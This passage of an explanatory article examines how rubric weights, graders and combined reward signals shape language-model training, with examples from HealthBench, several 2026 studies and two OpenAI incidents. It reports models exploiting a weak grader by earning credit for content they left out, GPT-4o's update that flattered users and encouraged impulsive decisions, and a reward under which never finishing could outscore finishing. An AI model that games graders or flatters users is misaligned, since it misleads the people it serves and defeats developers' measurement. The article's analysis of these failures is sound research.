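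An answer can earn the points for a criterion only once, whereas the racing boat could pass the same checkpoint 40 times. So the accumulation errors behind many of the bad Hungry-Thirsty rewards are less of a danger here. But the points still determine how much meeting one criterion makes up for missing another.

### How one number changes the winner

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever, and a developer grades two answers with this rubric:

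| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| says which symptoms need urgent care | 5 | yes | no |
| asks how old the child is | 3 | no | yes |
| avoids medical jargon | 3 | no | yes |
| total | 11 | 5 | 6 |

Answer B wins by a point. If the developer raises the first criterion from 5 points to 7, answer A wins by 7 to 6. If the developer then splits the jargon criterion into one for plain words and one for short sentences, each worth 3 points, answer B wins again with 9 points if it meets both. The splitting bias that decision analysts found in importance weights could enter a rubric this way.

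Many developers train with an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that in a group of two, the better answer always gets an advantage of about 0.71 and the worse one about −0.71, whatever the margin. Raising the first criterion from 5 points to 7 would therefore reverse what the model learns from these two answers.

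Real groups are larger, often 4 to 16 answers, so margins matter more. But a criterion has no effect on the advantages, however many points it carries, if every answer in the group meets it or every answer fails it. If the answers differ on only one criterion, its points cancel out, because they scale the top and bottom of the fraction equally. A criterion's influence thus depends on how the model currently behaves as well as on how many points it carries.

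### Rubrics from physicians

The best-known example of expert-written rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to measure how well models handle health conversations, not as a reward for training them. It has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned compared with the maximum possible, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

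Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that every conversation counts equally in the final average, however many criteria it has. A 5-point criterion therefore makes up half the score in a rubric with a maximum of 10 points but a twentieth in one with a maximum of 100.

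OpenAI also collected physicians' judgements on whether answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed about whether a given answer met a given criterion in 22.5% of cases, which is only somewhat better than chance. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so two who answered at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases.

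Missing information explains some of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out context, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The figure was 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain, so disagreement seems to come more from incomplete questions than from unsettled science. But these categories account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

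These figures don't measure agreement on the point values. The physicians judged, yes or no, whether answers met criteria that somebody else had written, so they could all agree that an answer fails to mention urgent care and still differ on whether it should lose 3 points or 10.

### Hand-set, equal and fitted weights

Other researchers soon used rubrics, including HealthBench's, for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each prompt and label every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

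The language model had also suggested its own points. In the two sample rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published, it gave essential criteria 5 points, important ones 3 or 4, optional ones 2 and pitfalls −1. The two scales roughly agree on the first three labels, but a pitfall counts 90% as much as an essential criterion on the hand-set scale and only 20% as much on the model's.

In one experiment, they trained a small model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, using model-written rubrics:

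| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| all criteria, with importance labels | 37.2% |
| all criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |
| essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Removing the labels did not hurt performance, even though the test used the physicians' points. The 1.6-point difference is small and may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the labels helped. Leaving out criteria seems to have mattered more than leaving out the labels for their importance.

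Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving a grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10, so that nobody had to choose a weight for each criterion. This method did best overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. But the rating then depends on how the grader weighs the criteria against each other, which a developer can't inspect or adjust.

*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) offers similar evidence that exact weights often matter little. It combined two rubric-based rewards in ratios of 5:3, 1:1 and 3:5, and the results differed by at most 1.3%. It also gave hard rules and general principles equal weight, and concluded that their relative importance was not the main influence on training.

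One likely reason is that good answers tend to meet more criteria of every kind, and weights matter only when criteria conflict, as in the fever example. An average over thousands of prompts can hide such conflicts, including the few where the wrong choice would be dangerous.

Developers also tune rubric weights by trial and error. Loye, Su and colleagues (*RUBAS*, 2026) trained agents that use software tools and scored them on safe tool use, safe inputs to the tools, safe replies and helpfulness. They chose the four weights by comparing the results of different settings, and used separate weights for harmless, sensitive and harmful requests. On one model, their method cut the average risk score across four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, but the model's score for using tools correctly also fell, from 83.7% to 79.5%.

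Their reward also includes numbers outside the rubric. A run that reaches its length limit before finishing gets −0.5, while a finished run gets between −1 and 1, minus 0.6 if the agent leaves out its reasoning. An agent that meets less than a quarter of the criteria, by weight, would score higher by never finishing. That may be sensible for a harmful request, where stalling is better than helping, but it is harder to defend for a harmless one. Nothing in the results suggests that the agents exploited this, but the choice between finishing badly and not finishing is similar to the driving audit's comparison of crashed and parked cars.

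The main alternative is to fit the weights to data. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) warns that weights assigned by a language model can overemphasize secondary behaviour. For each coding task, its method keeps the rubric's wording fixed and searches for weights that rank past attempts in the same order as their actual outcomes. This works when there is an outcome to fit, such as whether the code passed its tests, but a conversation about a child's fever rarely provides one.

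### When a lower weight changes nothing

A developer who lowers a reward's weight expects that reward to influence the model less. Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight can fail to do this if one reward is much easier to earn than another. They trained models to solve mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another reward of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words).

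With equal weights, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one, which is probably not what anyone intended. The models quickly learned to write short answers, and their accuracy fell at first. The natural remedy is to lower the weight on length, but only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed that share by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

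Changing the form of the reward worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, so a short wrong answer received no reward. The table shows one model's AIME results under GRPO and their method, GDPO, which rescales each reward separately before adding them.

| Length reward | Method | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
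| for any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| for any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| only for short correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| only for short correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

After this change, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of long answers, as a developer would expect. The new rule rewards brevity only if the answer is right, a priority that the developers could state in words but could not express with any pair of weights in the original sum.

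### Graders that reward missing content

The examples so far assume that the grader correctly decides which criteria an answer meets. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) show that this assumption can fail. They trained a model on HealthBench with a small language model as the grader, then had three stronger models grade its answers to new prompts. The training reward rose while the stronger graders' scores fell.

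To find out why, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and deleted the content that a criterion required, leaving only generic statements. One grader still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and another for 69.8%. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines vary by region, and the grader counted the criterion as met.

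Changing a criterion's weight doesn't correct mistakes in judging whether an answer meets it. If answers that don't ask about location are credited with asking, giving that criterion more points only increases their reward. Fan and Yoon instead reword vague criteria and require evidence that the answer meets each criterion.

Modest grading errors can matter as much as the choice of points. In the fever example with 7 points for urgent care, answer A should beat answer B by 7 to 6. If the grader independently misjudges each criterion one time in ten, B scores higher about 18% of the time. Independent errors partly average out over many prompts, but errors that favour a particular style do not, and the model can learn to use that style more.

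Fan and Yoon's method also adjusts the weights during training. It gives more weight to kinds of criteria that the model often fails and less to those it has mastered, within limits that stop a "nice-to-have" criterion from outranking a comparable "must-have" one. The resulting weights, like the novelty bonus for the worm-eating bird, are a poor guide to what the developers value.

### From a constitution to 89 weights

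In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to make such weights readable. They started with the constitution Anthropic publishes to describe how its Claude models should behave, and used a Claude model to turn it into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Many items rarely came up in their tests, so they used only 89.

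They fitted the weights separately for three open models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. Each model scored a set of candidate answers on the 89 items. It was then given the full constitution and ranked the candidates by repeatedly picking the one that best matched the constitution from those left. They treated an answer's reward as the weighted sum of its 89 scores and fitted the weights with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that covers whole rankings as well as pairs.

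Each fit used about 800 rankings. No people took part in the ranking, so the weights reflect a model's interpretation of the constitution, which may differ from what its writers intended.

Gaebler and colleagues compared the rubric rewards with five existing reward models, which are neural networks that score answers without showing their reasons. On requests where helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm, the rubric rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the five reward models about as well as those five agreed with one another. The rubric rewards for GPT-OSS agreed less, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was also lower on the other topics tested. This is only a rough check, because existing reward models have faults too, such as favouring flattery.

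One of the fitted weights was clearly wrong. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, but Gemma's weight on it was positive. Qwen's was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. A developer could see the wrong sign and change it, whereas in an ordinary reward model the error would have been hidden among millions of numbers.

Gaebler and colleagues then changed some weights by hand and trained models on the results:

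| Change to the weights | Effect on the trained models |
|---|---|
| more for conservative arguments, less for liberal ones | answers became more conservative, including on topics left out of training |
| more for four kinds of helpfulness | answers became more helpful and also more harmful |
| a penalty for bending towards or away from the user's opinion | ratings of a text depended less on whether the user said they liked it |

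They measured most of these changes in standard deviations of the original reward across the candidate answers, so a change of 1 has a definite size, much as swing weighting ties a weight to a range. The political and helpfulness weights also had largely independent effects, although rewarding helpfulness made some models more liberal.

The second row shows that harm rose even though Gaebler and colleagues left every weight on harm unchanged. This happened because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often a harmful one. Even when the weights are readable, someone still has to decide how much harm to accept for how much help.

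The training also optimized the reward less strongly than ordinary reinforcement learning does. For each prompt, the model learned to imitate whichever of a few prepared answers scored highest on the reward. Unlike Fan and Yoon's model, it could not search for new answers that would exploit the grader. It is an open question whether hand-set changes stay this predictable under stronger optimization.

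### Two accounts from OpenAI

Companies rarely explain how their reward signals went wrong, but OpenAI has done so at least twice. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

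The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

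Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but their effects can add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.15 higher. Adding either new signal leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.05, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or shown how much each change contributed.

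OpenAI's checks missed the problem because none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The new version did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The users' approval was weak evidence because the new signal already rewarded the model for getting that kind of approval.

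OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

OpenAI traced this to the reward signal meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because the models were later trained on text that models had written. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too.

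### Is this the same problem as one designer's?

The GPT-4o case resembles the work of an individual designer in several ways. OpenAI combined signals, looked at the resulting behaviour and adjusted, as most of the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey did. Adding a new term changed the effective weight of the old ones even though nobody had changed them directly, and the checks covered only behaviour that somebody had thought to measure.

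The goblins are a weaker parallel because the fault lay more in the feature than in its weight. The signal was supposed to measure playfulness but partly measured creature words, which in Pan and colleagues' terms is closer to an ontological error than to misweighting. Halving the weight might have reduced the number of goblins, but it would also have reduced the playfulness OpenAI wanted.

Driving rewards are based on familiar quantities such as metres and collisions, so anyone can work out that a crash penalty of 2 is too small. A learned score for helpfulness or user approval has no such unit, and its meaning can shift as the model starts producing answers unlike those the grader was trained on. So when a language model misbehaves, its developers have to find out whether a signal has the wrong weight or measures the wrong thing. Deletion tests like Fan and Yoon's and comparisons like the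 one that exposed the goblins can help, because both examine the grader without changing any weights.
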